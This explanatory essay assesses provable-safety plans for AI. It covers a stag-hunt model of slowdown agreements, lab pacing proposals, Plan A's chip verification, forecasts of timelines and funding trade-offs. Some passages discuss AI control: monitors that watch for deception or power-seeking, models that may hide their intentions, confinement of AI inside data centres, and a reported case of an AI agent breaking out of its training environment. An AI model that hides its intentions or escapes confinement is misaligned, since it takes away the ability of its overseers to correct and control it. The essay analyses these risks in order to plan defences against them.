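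Events since then support both sides. AI can now write large amounts of correct code and new mathematics, so the assistants that Kolly and Segerie hoped for exist, at least for formal work. But METR's assessment suggests that AI is also speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which is roughly the danger they had in mind. Any period with capable assistants and no acceleration seems to have been short.

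The objection is strongest against a model of everything. One reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's post doubted that the plan could certify even a robot factory, which he considered roughly the minimum for it to be useful. A model of one grid needs an assistant that can turn engineering documents into equations and engineers who can spot its mistakes, not an AI that understands two million papers. Dickson's argument about expert labour is also weaker here, because experts have already built good grid models, although not in a form that a proof checker can use. It remains strong for biology, where thousands of AI scientists would still have to wait for the same cell cultures.

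### Which steps will stay slow

The table ranks the steps from the easiest for AI to speed up to the hardest. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| Step | Human time | Physical time | Institutional decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the modelling language | Medium | None | Low |
| Turning an agreed aim into a specification | Medium | None | Low |
| Auditing the model and the specification | High | None | Low |
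| Showing that a proof belongs to a particular machine | Medium | Medium: somebody has to inspect the hardware | Medium |
| Deciding how much risk to accept, and who bears it | Medium | None | High |
| Validating a grid model | Medium | High: months for routine parts, years for rare failures | Medium |
| Validating a model of new pathogens | High | Very high, and perhaps impossible | High |

Steps that mainly take human time are the easiest to speed up because AI can make each reviewer faster and a funder can hire more reviewers. Institutional decisions are harder to speed up, though a frightened enough government can sometimes decide in a week. Waiting for a rare failure is the hardest step to shorten because nobody can make the failure happen sooner. AI can reduce the wait by choosing better experiments or finding old records, but it can't eliminate the wait where no records exist.

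For ordinary software, the last two rows don't apply, since a program's behaviour depends on code that anyone can copy and run. A team can test its specification against hired attackers within a week, as ARIA's cybersecurity projects are supposed to do. For a power grid, the slow steps don't require a better prover, so operators could start collecting the data and regulators could start choosing the acceptable risk years before anyone has a controller to certify.

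## Does the plan depend on an agreement to slow down?

Dalrymple's 2024 plan depended on an agreement to slow down. A gatekeeper protects the public only from AI that operates behind it, so every leading developer would have had to keep its superhuman AI behind a gatekeeper for years, even when running it freely would be more profitable. Dalrymple argued that rivals might accept this out of self-interest, and supported the argument with a small game-theory model. AI companies and forecasters have since proposed their own limits, which rely little on proofs about AI.

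### The bargain in the 2024 thesis

In the most hopeful version of the plan, the programme would convince scientists that developers can restrict frontier AI to systems with quantitative guarantees and still make progress. Those systems would eventually defend humanity against rogue AI well enough for people to use superhuman AI freely. According to Dalrymple, rivals would agree to this path only if the restrictions lasted less than 15 years and the guaranteed systems produced more than 5% of the value that unconstrained AI would in the meantime.

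The programme's tools would also help to police the agreement. Dalrymple imagined the modelling language and proof checker as a shared platform on which rivals could check certificates from each other's AI systems. A company might show that its AI met an agreed specification without handing over the AI. It would use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. Such proofs need a lot of extra computing power, although the amount is falling.

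### A race with two players

In Dalrymple's model, two players, such as two companies or governments, each choose between a safe design and mainstream AI. One of them wins the race, and the winner's design determines the risk of an accident. If there is an accident, both players get 0. A player who wins with mainstream AI and avoids an accident gets 1.

Dalrymple chose these inputs:

- Mainstream AI has a 50% chance of causing an accident, and the safe design has a 0.6% chance.
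- Two players with the same design are equally likely to win. A player who chooses the safe design against a mainstream rival wins only 5% of the time.
- If there is no accident, losing to mainstream AI leaves a player with 10% of the winner's value. Losing to a safe design leaves 99%, because its owner is supposed to share the benefits.
- The safe design restricts AI for *T* = 10 years. During that time it earns a fraction α0 = 16.9% of what mainstream AI would earn, and afterwards it earns the full amount.
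- Future earnings lose value at 5.33% a year, the US central bank's interest rate at the time.

The last two inputs determine α, the share of mainstream AI's total value that the safe design keeps:

α = α0(1 − γ^*T*) + γ^*T*, where γ = 1/1.0533.

Since γ^10 is about 0.595, the first ten years account for 40.5% of the total and all later years for 59.5%. The safe design therefore keeps 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 66%, of the total value.

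The expected payoff to a player in each case is:

- **Both choose safe:** 0.994 × 0.995 × 0.663 = 0.66. The 0.995 is the average of the winner's full share and the loser's 99%.
- **Safe against a mainstream rival:** 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.663 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.08.
- **Mainstream against a safe rival:** 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.99 × 0.663 = 0.51.
- **Both choose mainstream:** 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.28.

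| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses safe** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **Player chooses mainstream** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

A player does better by choosing safe if the rival chooses safe (0.66 versus 0.51), and by choosing mainstream if the rival chooses mainstream (0.28 versus 0.08). Both "all safe" and "all mainstream" are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by switching alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Both players prefer "all safe", but a player who chooses safe alone gets the worst result in the table.

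The decision comes down to trust. If *q* is the probability that the rival chooses safe, then choosing safe pays better when

0.656*q* + 0.080(1 − *q*) > 0.508*q* + 0.275(1 − *q*).

This holds when *q* is above about 57%, so each player has to think the other somewhat more likely than not to cooperate. Dalrymple doesn't calculate this threshold, but it follows from his inputs.

In a stag hunt, players who believe each other's promises have no reason to break them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, so an agreement needs enforcement. Axios applies the second description to AI companies in its headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Dalrymple's model can describe either game, depending on the inputs.

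### How much the answer depends on the inputs

The results below come from rerunning the model with one input changed at a time, and are not Dalrymple's own figures. "None" means that even complete trust in the rival wouldn't make the safe design the better choice.

| Input changed | Payoff if both choose safe | Payoff for mainstream against a safe rival | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.66 | 0.51 | 57% |
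| Restricted period of 5 years | 0.80 | 0.51 | 40% |
| Restricted period of 15 years | 0.54 | 0.50 | 83% |
| Restricted period of 20 years | 0.46 | 0.50 | None |
| Accident risk of mainstream AI 70% | 0.66 | 0.32 | 23% |
| Accident risk of mainstream AI 40% | 0.66 | 0.60 | 82% |
| Accident risk of mainstream AI 20% | 0.66 | 0.79 | None |
| Discount rate of 1% | 0.91 | 0.52 | 32% |
| Discount rate of 10% | 0.48 | 0.50 | None |

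"All safe" stops being stable when cheating gives a player the same payoff as cooperating. With Dalrymple's accident risks, this happens when α falls to about 0.505 (the solution to 0.989α = 0.475 + 0.049α). If everything else stays the same, α reaches that level at a *T* of about 17.4 years. With *T* fixed at ten years, "all safe" stops being stable and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the players put the accident risk of mainstream AI below about 34%.

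Dalrymple's limits of 15 years and 5% are slightly too generous in combination. For "all safe" to be stable, the restricted period would have to end within 14.2 years if the safe design earned exactly 5%, and a 15-year period would require earnings of at least 8.6%. Profits matter less than time, because even if the safe design earned nothing until the restrictions ended, "all safe" would be stable with a restricted period of up to 13 years.

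The discount rate has a much larger effect. At 1%, which Dalrymple uses in a separate chart for players who care about the distant future, the limit on *T* rises from 17 years to 91. At 10%, it falls to 9.5 years. A government that plans for its citizens' grandchildren could therefore accept a restriction that a company with impatient investors would reject. If AI made the economy grow explosively, interest rates might rise far above 5%, which would shorten the acceptable period just as the agreement became important.

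### A safe option that doesn't exist yet

Dalrymple calls the 50% accident risk "minimally confident" because it lies halfway between certainty of an accident and certainty of none. The figure isn't based on evidence, which is defensible as a starting point for someone who knows nothing, but the players will act on their own beliefs. A chief executive who puts the risk at 10% would choose mainstream AI even if every rival had promised to be safe. If the risk is above about 93%, the safe design is the better choice even against a mainstream rival.

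Evidence of danger could therefore do more to bring about an agreement than faster research on guarantees. Raising the perceived accident risk from 50% to 70% cuts the trust needed from 57% to 23%, while halving the restricted period to five years cuts it only to 40%.

A model with two equal players also makes agreement look easier than it is. If a company has four rivals, any one of which could spoil the outcome by choosing mainstream AI, it would need to be about 87% confident that each of them won't, assuming their choices are independent. When players are unequal, the leader is harder to persuade because it has more to lose by waiting. A player that would win 80% of races between identical designs needs 69% confidence in its rival, while the rival needs only 29%.

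The most serious problem is that Dalrymple's players choose between two existing designs. He labelled the example with the ten-year period "Reality after a successful programme". But a player today can't choose the safe design because nobody has built it, and ARIA has dropped the pilots that were meant to show that a gatekeeper works.

The model can give a rough idea of the effect of waiting. Suppose both players had to hold back their superhuman AI, earning nothing from it, until the safe design was ready, and only then began the ten years of restricted use. "All safe" would remain stable only if the wait were shorter than about five years. Even this limit assumes that both players are sure the method will eventually work.

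Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade developers to agree to slow down. If timelines are so short that superhuman AI would otherwise arrive before the demonstration, developers would have to agree first, to give researchers time to finish it. They would be much harder to persuade, because they would be giving up large profits for something that might not work.

### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's answer

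By late 2026, AI companies were openly discussing such a request. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading lab to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down if necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

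These statements matter for Dalrymple's argument because they suggest that some of the players take the accident risk seriously. They don't show that anyone puts that risk above 34%, and people who sign a conditional request may still disagree about when to act on it.

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) explains that the limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman did not propose stopping development, and in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*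 they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word or piece of a word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of 1 in 8 would have a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower scores. The exponent is called the loss. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee considered perplexity a better basis for pacing than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

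Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores, while acknowledging that they would help competitors see where the company stood. In a stag hunt, sharing valuable information is better evidence of willingness to cooperate than a promise, because a company that planned to cheat could easily make the promise but would prefer to keep the information private.

In response, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed shared measures but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures only the first stage of training, not the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to break into computers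 if only one had been trained to do so.

In both OpenAI's proposal and Kaplan's discussion of it, a lab would pass a limit by showing that it could understand and monitor its AI well enough, and formal proof isn't required. Proof might still help enforce a limit. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that a model's loss on an agreed text was above the limit without revealing the model, but it couldn't show that the lab had no better model elsewhere.

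OpenAI wants a limit partly for reasons that a certificate could not address. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the company's concern that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. A limit on capability gives some protection against dangers that nobody thought to specify, which a proof does not.

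The proposal is still incomplete as a way to buy time. Constantin points out that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. The length of each stop isn't fixed either, because it would depend on how quickly monitoring improved. If monitoring were already good enough, there would be no stop.

Labs' voluntary delays have been short. In September, according to Constantin, OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models because an AI agent had broken out of its training environment. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would postpone the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve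 later ones. A six-week delay is long enough for most of one ARIA cybersecurity cycle, but it would make no difference to work that needs years of data on generator failures.

Anthropic also plans to invite in independent evaluators. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the evaluators will "verify safety practices", report incidents and track such things as how much AI research AI does by itself. This kind of verification is an audit. It could show rivals whether Anthropic keeps its promises, which players in a stag hunt need to know, but it doesn't prove anything about how an AI system will behave.

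### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published a much more detailed proposal in July 2026. Plan A is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in the late 2020s to prevent a runaway acceleration of AI research. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a co-author of *AI 2027* who also wrote parts of the new scenario, explains how the agreement would work without trust:

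1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and manufacture.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres. The group expects them to find 98.5%.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side can send inspectors and monitor what the other is computing.
4. They set a common ceiling on AI capability and raise it together.

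Under Plan A, AI reaches the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s. The countries then hold it there while large numbers of AI researchers work on alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its developers intend. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. Kokotajlo said in an interview that his median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028 (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Plan A would therefore add roughly a decade.

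Nearly all the verification in Plan A concerns compliance, meaning where the chips are and what they are doing. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10bn and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Monitoring chips is a much easier technical task than certifying what a superhuman AI will do, so Plan A's schedule doesn't depend on the schedule for provable safety.

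In the essay's plan, proofs about AI come late and are only a hope. In the best case, AI researchers would replace today's systems with "more mathematical" ones and prove that these were aligned, or at least that they would accept correction. Until then, safety would depend on confining the AI. Guards would search people leaving the data centres, connections to the outside would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI from other companies would watch for suspicious behaviour.

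Plan A has its own time limit. The group estimates that a country that hid 1.5% of its AI chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with them. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would make dangerous AI easier to train in secret. Dalrymple derived a similar limit from interest rates and a guess about accidents, so the two figures don't support each other.

Kokotajlo is also far less optimistic than Dalrymple about the safe path. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A happens, which is 25 times the accident risk Dalrymple assigned to the safe design. If 15% replaces Dalrymple's figure in his model and the other inputs stay the same, "all safe" is still stable at ten years, but the trust needed rises to 77% and the longest stable period falls from 17 years to 13.

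China might be easier to persuade than the United States. The essay argues that China would gain from an enforced tie because it is behind. This fits the unequal version of the model, in which the weaker player needs less trust. The United States would have to give up a lead. Plan A puts the probability of its plan, or something like it, at only 5% to 20%.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Role of verification | Time it would add |
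|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple's thesis, 2024 | Superhuman AI outside guaranteed systems | Central: rivals check each other's proof certificates | 10 years in the main example, and under 15 at most |
| Plan A, July 2026 | Large-scale AI computing and the capability of AI | Inspectors and devices check compliance; proofs about AI are a late hope | Roughly a decade |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Training and internal use of Anthropic's next models | Planned audits by outside evaluators, but no proofs | At least six weeks once, and a 14-day wait for each new frontier model |
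| OpenAI's common limits, with Kaplan's answer | Capability, measured partly by loss | Labs show that they can monitor their AI; no proofs required | No fixed period |

### What verified tools can do without a deal

The opposing view is that provable safety shouldn't wait for an international agreement. ARIA adopted a version of this view in 2026, when it judged a timely consensus on gatekeepers less likely and turned to tools that protect whoever installs them.

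OpenAI warned in a policy statement that today's most advanced capabilities will not stay inside a few labs, because open models will increasingly approach them. A limit that bound only a few companies would therefore do little against an attacker with a capable open model. The statement also cites Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a limited period in which frontier AI can help defenders. Proofs are a good use of that window because if a proof rules out a class of bugs, and its assumptions hold, no future model can find a bug of that class.

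A pause might also fail. Arms control between the United States and Russia lasted for decades under START and New START, but tensions over Ukraine led to the suspension of New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, according to the essay. An AI agreement that collapsed could leave the world worse off than no agreement, because chip production would have continued during it. Kokotajlo thinks the race might then resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power.

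Plan A is to destroy the data centres built since the deal if the deal breaks down. That would remove the extra computing power, but it's hard to believe that a government would destroy some of its most valuable property just as it began to fear a rival. A promise to do this would be more credible if each side could disable the other's new data centres, though that would create obvious dangers.

Delay would also make people wait longer for medical treatments that AI might discover, and leave them exposed to pandemics and nuclear war for more years without its help. The essay acknowledges this as a reason to limit a slowdown to decades, not centuries. It also predicts that the slower path would bring extremely rapid growth, so most of the benefits would arrive in the 2030s anyway. Delay looks more harmful to someone who doubts that forecast or thinks mainstream AI is fairly safe.

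Verified tools can't replace the time an agreement would provide. They protect particular programs and machines, and the slow steps in building a gatekeeper for a superhuman AI would still take years. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment even in a decade. He thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers could plausibly do so in a few years, but developers would first need time to make them trustworthy.

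The original aim of keeping the most capable AI behind gatekeepers depends on an agreement to slow down, and if timelines are short, that agreement has to come first. The revised ARIA programme doesn't need one because its aim is smaller.

Verified tools might also make an agreement easier to reach. The United States and China would each have to let the other's monitoring devices into its most sensitive data centres. Each would worry that a device might be used to steal secrets or might fail to report cheating. A proof could show that the device's software reports the agreed facts and sends nothing else, and both governments could check the proof without trusting whoever wrote it. They would still have to inspect the hardware. But the software could be small and conventional, the kind AI can already help verify, and work on it could begin before either government agreed to anything.

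## Could guarantees be ready in time, and is the work worth funding if not?

Verified software already exists. A gatekeeper for one power grid might be running in the early 2030s. A rule that keeps all powerful AI behind gatekeepers will probably come too late, if it comes at all. The case for funding differs for each of the three and depends on how much each would be worth if AI arrived sooner or later than expected.

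### Three meanings of "ready"

The date ranges here are judgements, based on the earlier evidence about proofs, data and regulators.

Verified software components come first. Two professors and Claude verified the xv6 kernel in 102 days, and ARIA's cybersecurity teams must finish by November 2027, so a useful collection of components should exist by 2028. Getting people to use them takes longer. The seL4 team published its proof in 2009, but attackers didn't test the kernel in a helicopter until 2015. Ammann's thesis describes a scale that runs from toy examples, through components and subsystems, to software that stays verified while its owners change it and attackers probe it. Water and power companies need this last kind of software, which they might have between 2028 and 2032.

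A gatekeeper for one physical domain, such as the batteries in the grid example, could be operating between 2029 and 2034. The early date is possible if a team starts in 2027, uses an existing language, replaces the neural network with ordinary code and finds an operator with good records of failures. The team might then need a year to write, audit and prove everything and another year for supervised trials. The late date applies if the team waits for ARIA's tools, starts in 2028, and spends two years on the model, two on collecting records from other grids and two on trials and a regulator's decision. ARIA dropped its own pilots, so somebody else may have to pay. An easier product, which Ammann's thesis also includes, is a planning tool that recommends an action with a checkable guarantee and leaves a person to carry it out.

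The hardest goal is a general requirement that powerful AI operate behind gatekeepers. In her reply to critics, Ammann aims the method at a range of AI capability. The range starts with AI that makes malicious people much better at causing large-scale harm, and ends with AI that can discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone, which a world model built on known physics might not include. ARIA concedes that dual-use AI is already openly available, so a general requirement has arguably come too late for the start of this range. Covering the rest would take an international agreement and models of many domains, including some in biology that nobody may ever be able to test. The mid-2030s seem the earliest plausible date for such a requirement.

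Whether any of this is soon enough depends on whose forecast is used. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. By transformative AI, he means AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

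The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives later dates. The median expert on its panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039. The definition of AGI is demanding, since the AI has to beat nine out of ten professionals at most tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

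| | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified software components | Available but little used | In routine use in some places | In wide use, if operators replace old systems |
| Gatekeeper for one physical domain | No | Possible | Likely, if somebody pays for it |
| Gatekeepers required for powerful AI | No | No | Possible but unlikely |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI, AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 35–65% | No figure | No figure |
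| Automated Coder, model of the AI Futures Project, August 2026 | No figure | At least 70% | About 90% |
| Transformative AI, Ord | No figure | About 20% | Below 50% |
| AGI, expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute | No figure | Below 20% | Below 20% |

If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, only software components have a good chance of being ready in time. On Ord's forecast, a grid gatekeeper would more likely than not be ready before transformative AI arrives, and on the panel's forecast, even a general requirement might be in place by then.

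The panel has already underestimated the pace of AI progress once. In April and May 2026, its median expert expected the best AI to reach a time horizon of 3.4 hours at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The panel also expected an eight-hour horizon by about 2030. With a doubling time of 129 days, the horizon would have grown from METR's 3.1 hours to eight hours by the end of October 2026. This is a reason to give the panel's dates less weight, though a poor forecast of a benchmark doesn't show that AGI is near.

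### Why faster AI may not help

Suppose a project would take *N* years without AI, and AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster. If the steps have to follow one another, the project takes

*N* × (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) years.

If AI does 75% of an eight-year project 20 times faster, the project takes 8 × (0.25 + 0.0375) = 2.3 years. If AI does only 50% of it at that speed, it takes 4.2 years. Computer engineers use the same formula, Amdahl's law, to calculate how much extra processors can speed up a program.

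Beyond this point, faster AI saves little time. Even infinitely fast AI would only cut 2.3 years to two, and 4.2 years to four. But raising the share of the work that AI can speed up from 75% to 85% would save nine months. For conventional software, 75% looks realistic or even low. For a grid controller, 50% seems closer, because measurements, audits and decisions take up so much of the time.

The same AI also speeds up AI research. Suppose powerful AI would otherwise arrive in six years and a safety project would take eight. If AI speeds up 75% of both jobs by a factor of 20, powerful AI arrives in 1.7 years and the project takes 2.3. The project still finishes late, but by seven months instead of two years. To finish first, it would need AI to speed up at least 83% of its work. A faster prover therefore helps the project finish before powerful AI arrives only if AI speeds up a larger share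 of safety work than of AI research.

There are two reasons for some optimism. In her early 2025 reply, Ammann argued that AI could become good at formal methods without setting off a sudden runaway in AI capabilities. She has been right so far, since AI became good at software proofs in 2026 and no runaway followed. AI research also has slow steps. In August the AI Futures Project changed its model to allow for the time needed to train new systems, which made very fast take-offs less likely. To allow for unknown delays as well, one of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, set a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI in a quarter of his simulated futures. Six months is enough for three of ARIA's eight-week cycles, but not for a study of rare generator failures.

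### If the acceleration comes in the last year

The formula assumes that AI speeds up the work from the first day, but on Kokotajlo's August estimates, most of the benefit comes late. AI makes programmers twice as fast at the start and 20 times as fast 21 months later, when the Automated Coder arrives. A team with the same speed-up would do about 12.6 years' worth of ordinary work in those 21 months, 81% of it in the last 12 months. A team that received each new model six months after the AI companies began to use it would do only about half as much.

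The order of the work then matters a great deal. Suppose a safety project would take eight years without AI, and powerful AI will arrive in four. AI gives the team no help for the first three years, and after that it does the suitable work 20 times faster.

| Share of the work AI can speed up | Slow steps first | Slow steps last |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3.25 years | 5.15 years |
| 50% | 4.2 years | 7.05 years |

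In the 75% case, the slow steps take two years. A team that does them first can spend the third year on proofs and let AI finish the rest in three months. If it starts with the proofs instead, it still has two years of slow work left after AI finishes them, so it misses the deadline by more than a year. In the 50% case, even a team that does the slow steps first misses the deadline by about ten weeks.

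The calculation makes early proof work look almost worthless. In the 75% case, a team that had finished the slow steps could stop work for the whole third year and delay the project by only 18 days. Real projects are more complicated than the calculation, because somebody must write a model before anyone can audit it, though operators can collect failure records without one.

### Preparing work for future AI

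Dalrymple argued in ARIA's interview that the programme should build its toolkit now so that the next generation of AI models can use it. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research raises a similar idea for AI safety research more widely. He suggests that, if timelines are short, researchers might do almost nothing but conceptual work, writing a hundred project proposals for later AI systems to carry out. He adds that he hasn't thought the idea through and that the counterarguments might be overwhelming.

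The last-year example suggests a counterargument. AI speeds up work like writing proof software the most, so an AI capable enough to need ARIA's toolkit might be able to write its own in a few weeks. The xv6 team's agents have already translated more than a million lines of proof from one language to another. A funder who expects that kind of AI should mostly pay for things it can't produce quickly, such as data, tested specifications and people who know how to review them.

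The best reason to build tools early is that AI companies could train their models on them, as Dalrymple hopes. A toolkit finished in late 2027 can influence only models trained after that. Early users also discover which specifications people misunderstand, which is slow work. But the approach relies on future AI being honest enough to help draft those specifications.

### Methods for the next two or three years

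In a January 2025 essay, Hobbhahn asked what an AI company should do if it expects to build AGI by 2027 and refuses to delay by more than three months. His median forecast at the time was that AI would be able to replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027. He thought that, with so little time, planners should assume no major scientific breakthroughs in alignment, no big treaties or laws, and only somewhat better versions of existing safety tools.

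He sets two minimum goals. The first is that nobody, including the AI itself, can steal the files containing the most advanced models. The second is that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research isn't secretly working against its developers, or at least fails if it tries. If people can trust or control that AI, it might do a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year.

His first priorities are methods that developers can apply to current models:

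- **Readable reasoning.** Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers should keep it honest and understandable, even if that doubles the cost of ordinary use and makes high-stakes use five times as expensive.
- **Monitoring.** Small, cheap programs watch a model's reasoning, actions and internal activity for signs of deception or attempts to gain power. Some are so simple that a company could run thousands at once for almost no extra cost.
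- **Control.** Developers assume that a model is plotting against them and arrange its work so that it can still do little damage.
- **Security, and tests** of whether all of this works.

Longer-term research comes second. Hobbhahn wants it to continue, but thinks that when time is short, "figuring out the fundamentals first is too risky of a bet". He was writing about research such as interpretability, but the argument applies just as well to a new mathematical language for world models. It is stronger now than when he wrote it, because the shortest forecasts leave perhaps a year.

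The argument is weaker against verified software, which could help with security, one of his first priorities. He doubted that a company could meet the strictest published security recommendations within two or three years, and warned that some protections would be ready in time only if work on them began early. He also wanted defences that fail for different reasons. A monitor may fail because a model has learned to hide its intentions. A proof doesn't have that weakness but fails if the specification is wrong, so using both is safer than relying on either.

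Hobbhahn called the essay a low-effort post and hoped that others would write better plans, perhaps for a prize. Someone announced a contest for AGI safety plans in July 2025. A reader who liked the essay commented that it assumed governments wouldn't act in time, and so relied mostly on AI companies and the researchers who can influence them. The reader thought this assumption was reasonable but also wanted plans built around government action. Such a plan might include developing ways to verify compliance with national or international AI rules, which is another use for small pieces of verified software.

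### Long programmes and broad timelines

Ord thinks that people who already work on AI risk may be putting too much of their effort into very short timelines. Experts disagree so much that a sensible planner should spread the odds over decades, as many of the experts do. When Ord wrote in 2026, even Kokotajlo gave a 37% chance that AI matching top experts would arrive after January 2033, though he has since moved his dates earlier.

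Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years from the first plan to any real effect. If transformative AI has a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within those five years, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have, though Ord once thought there was no time left to write another. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time, because the best option is often several times better than the next.

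A grid gatekeeper that takes five years would keep the same 80%. Under the AI Futures Project's November forecasts, even a project that paid off at the end of 2027 would keep only 35% to 65%, and a five-year project would keep less. Ord also advises people who plan for long timelines to avoid work that depends on today's companies, politicians or technology. A validated grid model fits this advice well, because the physics of power lines doesn't depend on who leads in AI.

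Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates how likely a timeline is from how much good someone could do in it. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It concludes that, to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, experienced researchers who can start today should focus on the earlier dates, and funders on dates closer to 2035.

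Money is harder to spend well in a hurry. If AI research is fully automated by 2027, there is little time to found organisations and train people, so skilled people will be scarcer than funds. After that, a funder may be able to hire any number of AI systems as researchers, without recruiting or training people. For provable safety, this suggests saving some of the money for AI systems that can write proofs cheaply, and spending now on work that takes years regardless of funding.

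The note's two authors also estimated how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover, on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible future. One put it at 0.27 for 2035 and 0.21 for 2027, and the other at 0.068 and 0.044. Their estimates differ about fourfold, but both think avoiding takeover is worth more in the 2035 world, by 29% and 54% respectively. Forethought warns that the same authors might have reached the opposite ranking on another day, so a funder shouldn't rely heavily on these numbers.

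A funder could also fund the urgent work first and postpone long projects until it is clear there is time for them. This works for proofs, which will get cheaper, but works badly for anything that has to build up over many years, as the note points out about training people and founding fields. Generator records have the same problem, because a funder who waits until 2030 can't collect sensor data from 2027.

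### Infrastructure that helps in any case

In her reply, Ammann argues that provable safety is worth serious investment even if the full plan fails, because more secure infrastructure would help people keep control of events while AI transforms society. In her thesis, she also makes an economic case, seeking applications that could each be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year in mature use. She hopes that working examples will also change what engineers and regulators believe is possible, an effect she expects to build up slowly.

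This is the most robust of the four arguments because it doesn't depend on a particular forecast being right. But it still depends on operators installing the software, which many would not do before the end of 2027. Public funding also makes a difference only for software that AI companies wouldn't have verified anyway.

### A funding example

A hypothetical funder has £10m to spend on one of three projects. Every number in this example is invented. Short timelines mean transformative AI arrives within three years, and long timelines mean it takes ten years or more. The funder gives short timelines a 60% chance. A grant "matters" if it prevents a serious harm that would otherwise have happened.

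| Project | Chance it matters if timelines are short | Chance it matters if timelines are long | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring current AI models | 10% | 4% | 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 4% = 7.6% |
| Verified components for infrastructure | 8% | 10% | 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 10% = 8.8% |
| Gatekeeper for a power grid | 1% | 20% | 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 20% = 8.6% |

The verified components win narrowly, but the result is fragile, as changing one assumption at a time shows. The scores are percentages except in the last row, where they are weighted.

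| Change | Monitoring | Components | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines have a 40% chance | 6.4 | 9.2 | **12.4** |
| Short timelines have an 80% chance | **8.8** | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| There is a 50% chance that companies would verify the same software anyway | 7.6 | 4.4 | **8.6** |
| The gatekeeper's chance of mattering under long timelines is 10%, not 20% | 7.6 | **8.8** | 4.6 |
| Success under long timelines is worth 40% more | 8.2 | 10.4 | **11.8** |

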